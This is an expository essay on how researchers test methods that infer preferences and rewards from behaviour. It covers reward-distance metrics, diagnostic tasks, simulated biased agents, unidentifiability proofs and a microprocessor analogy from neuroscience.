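Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, try to infer both from how choices change with experience. At the University of Sydney, 103 people each chose 20 times between two routes. One always took 5 minutes. The other took 2 minutes with 60% probability and 7 minutes otherwise, but participants knew only that it would take between 2 and 7 minutes. They made half of their choices in a driving simulator and half in an online questionnaire.

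In the model, each driver has an expected time for the uncertain route and updates it after each trip on that route, using the same rule as the slot-machine player. A driver may also prefer one route by a fixed amount that does not depend on travel time. Take two drivers with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5. The first expects the uncertain route to take 7 minutes and has no fixed preference. The second expects it to take 5 minutes but prefers the reliable route by 1 unit. Both have a 27% chance of taking the uncertain route.

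Suppose both try it and arrive in 2 minutes. The first driver now expects 4.5 minutes and has a 56% chance of taking it again. The second expects 3.5 minutes but still likes the reliable route as much as before, so the chance is only 44%. Their choices now differ because of the trip, and a longer series of trips would let an observer estimate both the expectation and the liking.

The method recovers the true values fairly well from simulated drivers. The correlation between true and recovered values was about 0.95 for the initial expectation, between 0.88 and 0.92 for the likings and the learning rates, and between 0.78 and 0.89 for β. But the method assumes that experience changes what drivers expect and not what they like. Sfeir and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not include familiarity with a route. Fitting it could therefore give similar results for a driver who grew fond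 of a route by driving it and one who learned that the route was fast.

### How to score a recovered reward

As in the corridor, a score that compares rewards number by number can be too strict. It would reject the shaped reward in the first house, where that reward leads to perfect behaviour. An alternative is to let an agent plan with the recovered reward and measure what it loses:

regret = V(best policy for the true reward) − V(best policy for the recovered reward),

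where V is the expected total of the true reward. Starting from the hall, the shaped reward has a regret of 0 in the first house and 1 in the second, the most possible. Villin and colleagues therefore score a reward by its worst regret across all the available environments.

Regret measures what usually matters in practice, but someone has to compute a policy for every environment, and a bad planner can make a good reward look bad. Researchers have also looked for ways to compare two rewards directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first subtracts averages from each reward in a way that cancels any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is

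√((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor or an added constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

For example, the scores disagree when an AI orders one drink for a café customer who values tea at 10, coffee at 9 and milk at 0. Because the AI makes only one choice, EPIC just has to subtract the average value of the drinks before calculating the correlation.

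| Reward | Tea | Coffee | Milk | EPIC distance | Regret | Regret when the tea runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered, A | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovered, B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.82 | 0 | 9 |

An agent trained on reward B has no regret on an ordinary day, because B ranks the customer's favourite drink, tea, first. Reward A is much closer to the true reward by EPIC distance, but an agent trained on it orders coffee when the customer would prefer tea. When the tea runs out, the agent trained on A still orders the best remaining drink, while the agent trained on B orders milk. In this example, EPIC distance predicted performance after the change better than regret on an ordinary day did.

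EPIC is not always a good guide, though, because it gives possible and impossible moves equal weight unless the tester chooses the set of moves carefully. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low EPIC distance does not in general guarantee low regret. It introduces a family of distances that account for the environment's layout. One version replaces the reward for each move with a measure of how much better or worse the move is than the agent's usual behaviour, then puts both rewards on the same scale and measures the gap between them. If the gap is small, a policy that looks better under the recovered reward cannot be much worse under the true one, but if it is large, some policy that looks better is considerably worse.

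A STARC distance gives this guarantee for only one environment. For the shaped reward stored by room and action, the distance is zero in the first house and positive in the second. A researcher has to know how a new environment works to tell how a reward will do there.

With real people, there is no known reward to check the results against, so Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that two related algorithms inferred from the same behaviour. The average correlation was about 0.75 for crossing a road and 0.86 for overtaking on a highway. This agreement suggests that the result is stable, but two algorithms with similar assumptions can infer the same wrong reward.

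### Small tasks that isolate one fault

A single score on a complicated task does not show why a method failed. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual realistic benchmarks are also slow and unreliable, and introduces a set of small tasks that each test for one possible fault.

One task tests whether a method accounts for chance. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or gamble on a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a penalty of −100 otherwise. A competent expert takes the safe path, since the gamble is worth about −50 on average. Some IRL methods assume that the more total reward a route contains, the more likely an agent is to follow it, as if the agent could control chance outcomes. Such a method can infer a reward that favours the gamble, although the expert never took it.

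Another fault is treating everything after the end of an episode as worth exactly zero, as some programs do. If the rewards such a program learns are always positive, its agent avoids ending the episode, and if they are always negative, its agent ends it as soon as it can. The program can do very well on a task where that behavior happens to be correct, so *DERAIL* includes two tasks with the same layout. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the first task, where the agent should continue, and −1 in the second, where it should stop. A program with a built-in tendency to continue or to stop fails one of them.

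Other tasks add irrelevant random numbers to what the agent observes, or start the agent in different places during training and testing. Freire and colleagues ran a range of common algorithms on the tasks and found that performance depended heavily on implementation details. Two implementations of nominally the same algorithm could get different results, so a failure on a large benchmark may be only weak evidence against the idea behind a method.

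Freire and colleagues also examined a popular program that learns rewards from people's comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The small tasks suggested that the learning agent explored too little. If the agent never tries a route, no clip shows it and nobody can say they prefer it. Because the tasks run quickly, they could compare several remedies. Such tasks can reveal only the faults that somebody thought of, but they show researchers where to look when a method fails.

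### When the model generates its own test data

A recovery test usually generates its data with the same model that it then fits, which makes a success easy to misread. Sfeir and colleagues generated 100 synthetic datasets with their model of route choice. Each had 83 travellers, the number of real participants left after the researchers removed those who always chose the same route. The synthetic travellers had the same ages, incomes and other characteristics as the real ones and faced the same 20 choices. Sfeir and colleagues write that successful recovery is evidence that, among other things, "the cognitive assumptions hold when applied to real data".

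Recovering the settings from synthetic data cannot show that real participants learn from experience in the way the model assumes. The synthetic travellers learn that way because the program makes them. If the real participants had ignored their travel times and chosen by habit, the researchers could have generated the same 100 datasets and the model would have recovered the settings just as well, because the test doesn't use the real participants' choices.

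Success does support the narrower conclusions that the program probably has no serious errors and that 20 choices from each of 83 people would be enough to estimate most of the settings if the model were right. Sfeir and colleagues describe the exercise this way elsewhere, and say that such checks cannot replace a test on an independent sample.

The evidence about the real participants comes from how well the model fits their choices. Sfeir and colleagues compared it with a similar model in which nobody learns, using a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The learning model scored 1,740 and the other scored 1,776. This favours learning over fixed preferences, but neither model includes habit, so the comparison can't rule out habit as an explanation.

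The recovery test was also an incomplete check on the program. It used two groups of synthetic travellers and 18 settings, while the model that Sfeir and colleagues preferred for the real data has three groups and 30 settings. In one of those three groups, the liking for the reliable route rose by 3.70 between the simulator and the questionnaire. The synthetic changes came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which produces a value that high about once in 10,000 draws. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the model can measure a change that large.

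*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) recovered the settings of 200 simulated agents and concludes, more modestly, that this justifies using the model with empirical data. That is fair if it means the model is worth trying, since a model that fails on data it generated would be no use on other data.

Researchers can make the test less circular by generating some of the data with other models. One of the slot-machine models in Wilson and Collins describes a player who tends to repeat recent choices and ignores the payouts. Such a player may settle by chance on the machine that pays 80% of the time, and a researcher fitting the learning model could then mistake habit for learning. Wilson and Collins recommend including serious competing models like this one in the comparison.

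*How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) used a *confusion matrix* to check whether its models could be told apart. The researchers generated data from each model, fitted all the models to each dataset, and compared the fits. The comparison selected the model that had generated the data every time. This shows that the data can distinguish the candidate models, but a person who follows none of them will still be assigned to one.

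Kim and colleagues are more explicit about circularity, stating that the simulated agents in their recovery test use the model's own policies. They assume that people plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Their program learns four policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, between 2 and 10 in the road-crossing task. A component called the *router* then estimates how likely the person is to use each policy in each situation. For the recovery test, they generated new behaviour from each participant's fitted policies and router, then refitted the router. The policies stayed fixed during the second fit, so the test covers the planning depth but not the reward.

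Even this limited test exposed a weakness in Kim and colleagues' method for measuring how much a person's planning depth varies with the situation. The ranking of road-crossers by recovered value correlated only moderately (0.59) with the true ranking. The team then replaced each router with one that ignored the situation, which made the true variation zero. The median recovered value was still 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the original routers.

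This matters for the finding that human participants with higher anxiety scores seemed to vary their planning depth less, with a correlation of about −0.30. In the simulations, the recovered values correlated with anxiety at −0.17 when depth depended on the situation, and at −0.24 when it didn't. The finding could therefore come from differences in how often people use each depth overall, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A circular test can weaken a claim in this way because a measure that gives misleading results on agents built to fit the model is unlikely to do better on people.

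A second measure, the change in planning depth when a vehicle is near, did much better, and its recovered values ranked the road-crossers with a correlation of 0.90. But all the simulated agents chose their actions in the way the model assumes. A real person might always plan the same number of steps ahead but choose more erratically near a car, which the router could wrongly register as a change in depth. Kim and colleagues suggest repeating the test with agents that do not come from their model. If agents had a fixed planning depth and were erratic only near cars, any change in depth that the method reported would be an error.

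## Simulated agents with false beliefs and biases

In a recovery test, the experimenter hides the agent's reward from the method but usually gives it a model of how the agent plans, which nobody can do for a person. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that how an agent plans cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

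### One choice, three explanations

Suppose an agent that could have an apple or a banana takes the apple. At least three combinations of reward and planner fit this choice:

| Agent | Reward for the apple | Reward for the banana | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the apple whatever the rewards are |

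An AI should bring apples to the rational agent, bananas to the anti-rational agent, and either fruit to the indifferent agent. All three explanations still fit if the agent takes the apple another thousand times.

The general proof is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no reward. Watching the agent in a second house can resolve the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, but it does not help here because an unknown planner can ignore the reward in every house. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an AI does for such an agent, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

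Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both planner and reward. Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million bits long. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce all of that behaviour. The indifferent explanation is only a few bits longer than this minimum, because it just adds the instruction "do this whatever the reward is". A rational explanation can come equally close by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. The anti-rational explanation is the same except for two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward.

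An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer, and their whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which they do not define precisely. But the problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest, its exact opposite would be almost as short.

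They conclude that a method needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or a mistake, and that observation cannot provide them. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants. In a simulated test, the experimenter provides the assumptions by choosing the planner. Success then shows that the method can find the reward when it is given the correct planner. The experimenter can also deliberately give the method the wrong planner and measure how much worse it performs.

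### Giving the method the wrong planner

Chan and colleagues did this with the simulated agents described earlier. A rational agent works out the value V of each state from the rule

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where P is the probability of reaching state s′. They planted a bias by changing one part of the rule. An optimistic agent overestimates the probabilities of good outcomes, a loss-averse agent gives extra weight to negative rewards, and a myopic agent applies the rule for only a few steps.

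They then gave the method the usual Boltzmann planner with β = 10 instead of the biased one. Its inferences became so much worse that it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or walk to another reward, which it would reach three steps later. The method starts with even odds that the distant reward is worth 3 or nothing. It is worth 3, but the agent looks only two steps ahead and takes the near reward. With γ = 0.9, walking to a reward of 3 is worth 3 × 0.9³ = 2.19, so a Boltzmann agent with β = 10 would take the near reward only about once in 140,000 times. The method therefore assigns almost all its probability to the distant reward being worthless, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 11.9. A method that modeled the agent as myopic would keep even odds after this choice, so its log loss would stay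 at 0.69.

An assumed planner can be useful without being exactly right. In experiments with simulated agents, Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. Assuming the wrong kind of myopia also worked better.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the assumed planner. They measure the second error by *KL divergence*, the average difference between the logarithms of the true and assumed probabilities of a person's actions. If someone turns left 80% of the time and the model assumes 70%, the divergence is

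0.8 log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) = 0.026.

In their first theorem, Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a human model can be arbitrarily close to correct and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. They construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except at the exact angles that appear in the data. They point out that real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

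Their second theorem excludes cases like this. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least an amount c as the reward changes. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as some reward rises must not become more likely again as it rises further. The theorem then gives

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

With c = 1, a divergence of 0.026 limits the squared error to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models will steadily improve the inferred reward, but the theorem shows only that the limit on the error falls. The error itself could rise for a while and still stay within that limit. The theorem also assumes that perfect data would identify the reward.

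The two papers are consistent, because the theorem guarantees very little when the model is as wrong as it was in the myopic agent example. That agent was certain to take the near reward, but the model gave this a probability of one in 140,000, a divergence of 11.9.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases or with one derived from real people's demonstrations. The result with the derived bias is better evidence about people than a purely simulated result, although it comes from one game.

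### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues found that when the method knew the correct planner, every kind of bias except their version of loss aversion had a strength at which the agent revealed more about its reward than a rational agent did. They had expected the rational agent to be the easiest to learn from.

In one gridworld, a rational agent takes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward elsewhere is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic agent goes to the smaller reward only when it is worth 1. An observer can therefore infer the value of the smaller reward from the myopic agent's behaviour but not from the rational agent's.

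The driving simulation had a similar result. Each driver was approaching other cars and had one of four possible rewards, so guessing would give a log loss of 1.39. The table also shows how closely a second inference method's answer matched the true reward, with 1 for a perfect match in direction:

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Match with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
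| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the other cars, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Among those who planned three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared a lot about speed overtook by going off the road, and this behaviour was more informative partly because it was worse driving.

This result concerns the best case, because Chan and colleagues compared rationality with each bias at its most informative strength. Many other strengths made inference harder. They suggest asking people to act myopically when demonstrating a task to a robot, but had not tried this with people.

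### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred simulated agents' biases and preferences together, then asked people to make the same inferences. The agents walk through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. They may have false beliefs about which places are open, and they discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). This *hyperbolic discounting* can make an agent abandon its plans.

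For example, let k = 1. Donuts are worth 6 and are three steps away, while a vegetarian café is worth 11 and is five steps away on a route past the donut shop. At the start, the discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 for the donuts and 11/6 = 1.83 for the café, so the agent sets off for the café. One step from the donut shop, the values are 6/2 = 3 and 11/4 = 2.75, so the agent goes in for donuts. Evans and colleagues call an agent *naive* if it fails to foresee this switch. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes six steps, the café's discounted value at the start is 11/7 = 1.57, which is still more than the donuts'.

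A method that assumes agents make only random errors would have to treat the naive agent's odd route, or the sophisticated agent's detour, as noise. Evans and colleagues instead considered a range of possible agents and used Bayes' rule to infer each agent's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, the agent ate donuts twice and took a detour to the café once. A method that did not model temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts, because it had chosen them more often. Their method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café.

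They compared these inferences with people's in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the town, and showed them two earlier trips suggesting that it preferred the café. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour.
- They asked 71 other people to explain one of the routes without this information. Many suggested false beliefs, for example that the agent was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. For each route, the method and the people agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation.
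- They showed 50 people the three meals. Of these, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, close to the method's 59%.

The 54% had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so this result is also consistent with an even split. Still, it suggests that people don't simply count meals, which is roughly what the method without temptation does.

The people in these experiments were judges, and their own choices were not part of the test. Agreement with them shows that the method makes similar assumptions about what a mistake looks like. This is useful because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the method needs such assumptions. But people could share a wrong assumption, and Evans and colleagues make finding an alternative to human judgement a priority for later work.

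### Learning the bias from data

The method of Evans and colleagues can find only the biases on its list. Rohin Shah, who disputed the test on bacteria, had earlier worked on removing this limit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An AI that instead attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

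Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network, which takes a grid layout and a reward as inputs and returns a policy. They still needed assumptions because of the theorem, so they assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and combined this with one of two further assumptions.

One version assumes that the agent's reward is known in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, then holds it fixed while inferring the rewards in the others. If the agent walks towards a square it is known to want, that rules out a planner that always does the opposite of what would help. The other version assumes that the agent is close to optimal, and uses this as the starting point for learning the planner and rewards together.

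The simulated agents included naive and sophisticated discounters, myopic agents, and agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about the bias would have done better, even when the method was given some of the rewards.

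This is evidence against the networks of 2019 more than against the idea, because Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve with better neural planners. Even with a better network, the algorithms would still need one of the assumptions. To apply them to a person, researchers would have to know what the person wants in some tasks, or trust that the person acts nearly optimally.

### Demonstrators who are learning or unskilled

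The simulated agents so far had fixed biases, but people also get better with practice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that this learning can help an observer infer preferences. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so its presses reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. If an agent that is still learning likes apples and gets one, it becomes more likely to press the same button again, and the observer can infer its taste from that change.

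In one environment, Giles and Chan used four rewards that differed only by potential shaping. An experienced agent behaved identically under all four, while the behavior of a learner with β = 5 eventually revealed the true reward. The learner's advantage depends on the setting. In a gridworld with 25 possible rewards, learners could be more informative than experienced agents at β = 2, but less so at β = 10.

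The observer also has to know that the agent is learning. When the method assumed a fixed policy in the gridworld, even 181 demonstrations barely raised the true reward's probability above the initial 4%. Assuming roughly the right learning rule often raised it to 20% or more. The errors were worst for the earliest demonstrations, which supports letting people practise before recording them, as researchers usually do. Giles and Chan tested only simulated learners.

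Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume much less about how the learner learns. Their predictor copies the learner's last action in each state. For repeated choices in a single state, they prove that the predictor's total loss, compared with always taking the best action, is at most 1 point more than the learner's. If the learner loses 30 points over 1,000 choices, the predictor loses at most 31. With several states, the extra loss is at most the number of states. These guarantees cover only the best action. For learners that settle into Boltzmann behaviour, they only conjecture that a predictor can match that behaviour with a small total error.

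Other demonstrators may never become good at a task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from several unskilled agents that share one reward. Their method requires someone to declare an upper limit on how much each agent loses compared with the best policy, but it doesn't require a model of how each agent goes wrong.

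Suppose a firm declares that its courier who takes the motorway loses at most $2 a trip compared with the best route, and that its courier who takes the ring road loses at most $1. The method then discards every reward under which some route is more than $2 better than the motorway or more than $1 better than the ring road. If the motorway is actually $3 worse than the best route, the method discards the true reward. Demonstrations from more couriers cannot restore it, because they can only shrink the set of remaining rewards.

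Kim, Deshmukh and their co-authors prove that, if every declared limit is correct, the method can recover suitable rewards in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the agents' behaviour is close to optimal and their declared losses are small. In the second, no agent is close to optimal, but together they provide evidence against every seriously wrong reward. Without further restrictions, the method cannot rule out a reward that rates all routes equally.

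The researchers tested the approach in a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model. They report results consistent with the theory and better than those of the comparison methods. The declared limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. With human demonstrators, someone would have to judge how much a person is losing before knowing what that person wants.

### A robot that contradicts itself

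All of these methods look for a single reward function, which a person may not have. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong works through a procedure for an agent with contradictory preferences. His imaginary robot sorts red cubes, which he calls rubes, and blue eggs, which he calls bleggs. It has a bin for each. Someone asks it many questions about where it would rather have an object, and averages its answers into weights:

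- A rube in the rube bin is better than one in the blegg bin (weight 20).
- A rube in the rube bin is better than one on the floor (weight 12).
- A rube on the floor is better than one in the blegg bin (weight 12).

The step from the blegg bin to the rube bin is worth 20 directly but 24 by way of the floor, so no single set of values fits both.

In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong explains the flaw in his earlier attempt to convert each comparison into scores and add them up. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and coffee to water, and each comparison gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. Tea and coffee both end up with half a point, although the only direct comparison between them favours tea.

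In the full model, he looks for the values that conflict least with the answers. If the floor is worth 0, the rube bin v and the blegg bin −v, his result corresponds to minimising

20(2v − 20)² + 12(v − 12)² + 12(v − 12)²,

which gives v = 10.46. The robot cares slightly less about bleggs, with each weight lower by 3, and the same calculation gives 8.60 for them.

The procedure gave an unexpected result for a conveyor belt that carries objects out of the room. The robot dislikes seeing any object move along the belt, but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg elsewhere. Because no preference connected the two cases, the procedure gave both the same average value, so a blegg at the start of the belt got a positive value. Armstrong expected the value to start at zero and fall as the blegg moved along the belt.

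He had also given the robot two preferences about its own preferences. One is that only the bins should matter, which removes the belt and its strange values from the calculation. The other is that rubes and bleggs should count equally, which brings the two values closer together, to about 9.8 and 9.2.

The exercise has no planted reward, so nobody can score the result. The values on the belt looked wrong only because Armstrong had his own idea of what they should be, and they would have remained if he had not given the robot a preference that removed them. The model is still useful for finding such problems before anyone applies the procedure to people. Armstrong writes that it gave him an idea for a cleaner way to combine preferences.

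One commenter objected that people's answers can be wrong in ways they don't notice. For example, people struggle to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others. The toy robot's answers vary at random around the right weight, so averaging them works. If the robot instead answered "12" whenever the true weight was 12 or more, asking again would never show whether the weight was higher than 12. The commenter wanted a model that learns how answers go wrong from other kinds of data, but warned that a model with too many such layers might predict behaviour well without containing anything identifiable as a desire.

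### Several readings of the same program

Researchers can look inside a simulated agent, which might seem to solve the problem. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to a system:

- *Black-box* access reveals what it does in any situation.
- *White-box* access also reveals the algorithm that produces this behaviour.
- *Structured white-box* access adds labels for what the parts of the algorithm are, such as "beliefs" and "preferences".

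Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and the same algorithm can have several sets of labels. Suppose a robot's program stores two numbers for each of two doors, multiplies them and opens the door with the larger product:

| Door | x | y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The robot opens the right door. If x in its program is the probability that a door leads somewhere and y is how much the robot wants what is behind it, the robot prefers what is behind the right door. If the meanings of x and y are swapped, it prefers what is behind the left door but doubts that it can get there. A researcher can read the whole program without learning which interpretation is correct.

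Choosing the simplest description does not determine the right labels for the program's parts either. The indifferent agent's description, which treats the whole program as one large "action selector" with trivial beliefs and preferences, may be shorter than a sensible one because it does not have to specify boundaries between parts.

Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about how beliefs and preferences behave, such as that evidence changes beliefs faster than preferences. A tester could show the robot that the left door leads somewhere after all. If y for that door then jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 while x stays the same, y is probably the belief. Armstrong hopes that a few such assumptions will be enough to interpret a human brain, but acknowledges that human beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled for this to work.

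A commenter asked what would happen if no part of the program corresponded to preferences, and they existed only in an observer's calculation from the parts. In the thermostat, for example, the mechanism contains the gain k, but the weight on discomfort, k²/(1 − k), appears only in the observer's calculation. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, but thought they might turn out to be a natural one.

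Another commenter defended simplicity with the example of a hockey match. The teams switch ends for the second period, and a description that separates what a team wants from how it plays can cover both periods with one detail changed. Armstrong replied that people find this separation easy because they already have a theory of other minds, and that whether an AI would find it as simple is an empirical question. The example suggests that a short description of a team will include something like an aim. But a description in which the team wants the puck in its own net, and always does the opposite of what would get it there, fits the same play and is hardly any longer.

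## Worms, bacteria and a microprocessor as test systems

Researchers have not built a reward into worms or bacteria, but they can compare an inferred reward with other facts about these organisms that biologists know or can find out.

### What can stand in for a planted reward

One check compares the method's explanation with the known mechanism. If biologists have traced how a worm senses temperature, an explanation of the worm's movements based on something the worm cannot sense is mistaken. Another check uses lesions or mutations to remove a part whose function biologists already know. The inferred preferences should change in a way that fits that function, and removing an irrelevant part should leave them unchanged.

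Both checks reveal more about how an animal pursues something than about what it wants. Similarly, cutting the wire from a thermostat's sensor stops the thermostat from working properly, which shows that the sensor matters but doesn't show how much weight the designer gave to comfort.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment tests the preference more directly, because a reward and a habit often lead to different actions there. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a hypothetical experimenter who can build walls around a simulated agent in a grid of 100 cells. One cell is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the error in the inferred rewards stayed above 5 even at the best settings. Choosing informative mazes helped to identify the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, if the environments differ enough,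 an inferred reward will carry over to a new one even when the data do not fully determine it.

Testing an inferred reward by its predictions is weaker than comparing it with a known reward built into the system. Several different rewards may lead to the same correct prediction, and a wrong prediction may result from an error in the assumed planner rather than in the inferred reward.

### A chip that engineers understand completely

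Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine whose workings are already known. The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

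Engineers can explain the chip at several levels. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to an explanation like this.

| Analysis | Result | Why it fell short |
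|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several distinct "types" | The chip has only one physical type |
| Relating a transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong links for a few transistors | None of the five examples shown directly controls brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak between pairs but strong across the group | Brains give a similar pattern, so it reveals little about how the parts interact |
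| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some true links, such as from the decoder to the status bits | In one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | This does not explain how the chip processes information |

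They also destroyed the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

A neuroscientist might conclude that some of those 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, since the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition. Suppose one is needed for subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Destroying that transistor would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts during startup. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment from 2014,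 makes a similar point with a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that the video card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording had what Armstrong calls white-box access to a microprocessor, but their methods did not produce the labels, such as "register" and "adder", that make the chip intelligible. This result is relevant to the hope that complete access to a system's workings would reveal its goals. A method that looks for preferences inside a brain needs labels of that kind, and researchers agree much less about what those labels should be than they do for a chip. The study did not test value learning, and the chip is an odd candidate for it because it will run any program.

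### Whether the chip was a fair test

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a microprocessor and a brain "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, its connections change whenever it learns, and spare circuits take over when others fail. A processor's programs are separate from its circuits, but in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Sejnowski concluded that methods suited to one may not work on the other.

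Several of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has no randomness, no changing connections, and few spare circuits that could hide the effect of a lesion. Jonas and Kording also point out that it has far fewer parts than a brain and that they could manipulate all of them.

A better objection is that a microprocessor's programs are separate from its circuits. What makes Donkey Kong different is in the game's code, and the lesions damaged only the processor that all three games share. If an animal's wiring stores what it has learned, a lesion could remove something much more specific. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying a single neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* can have marked effects on its behaviour, though they do not count knowing where a function is located as understanding it. They add that the lesions would have been more meaningful if they had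 controlled exactly which code the chip was running.

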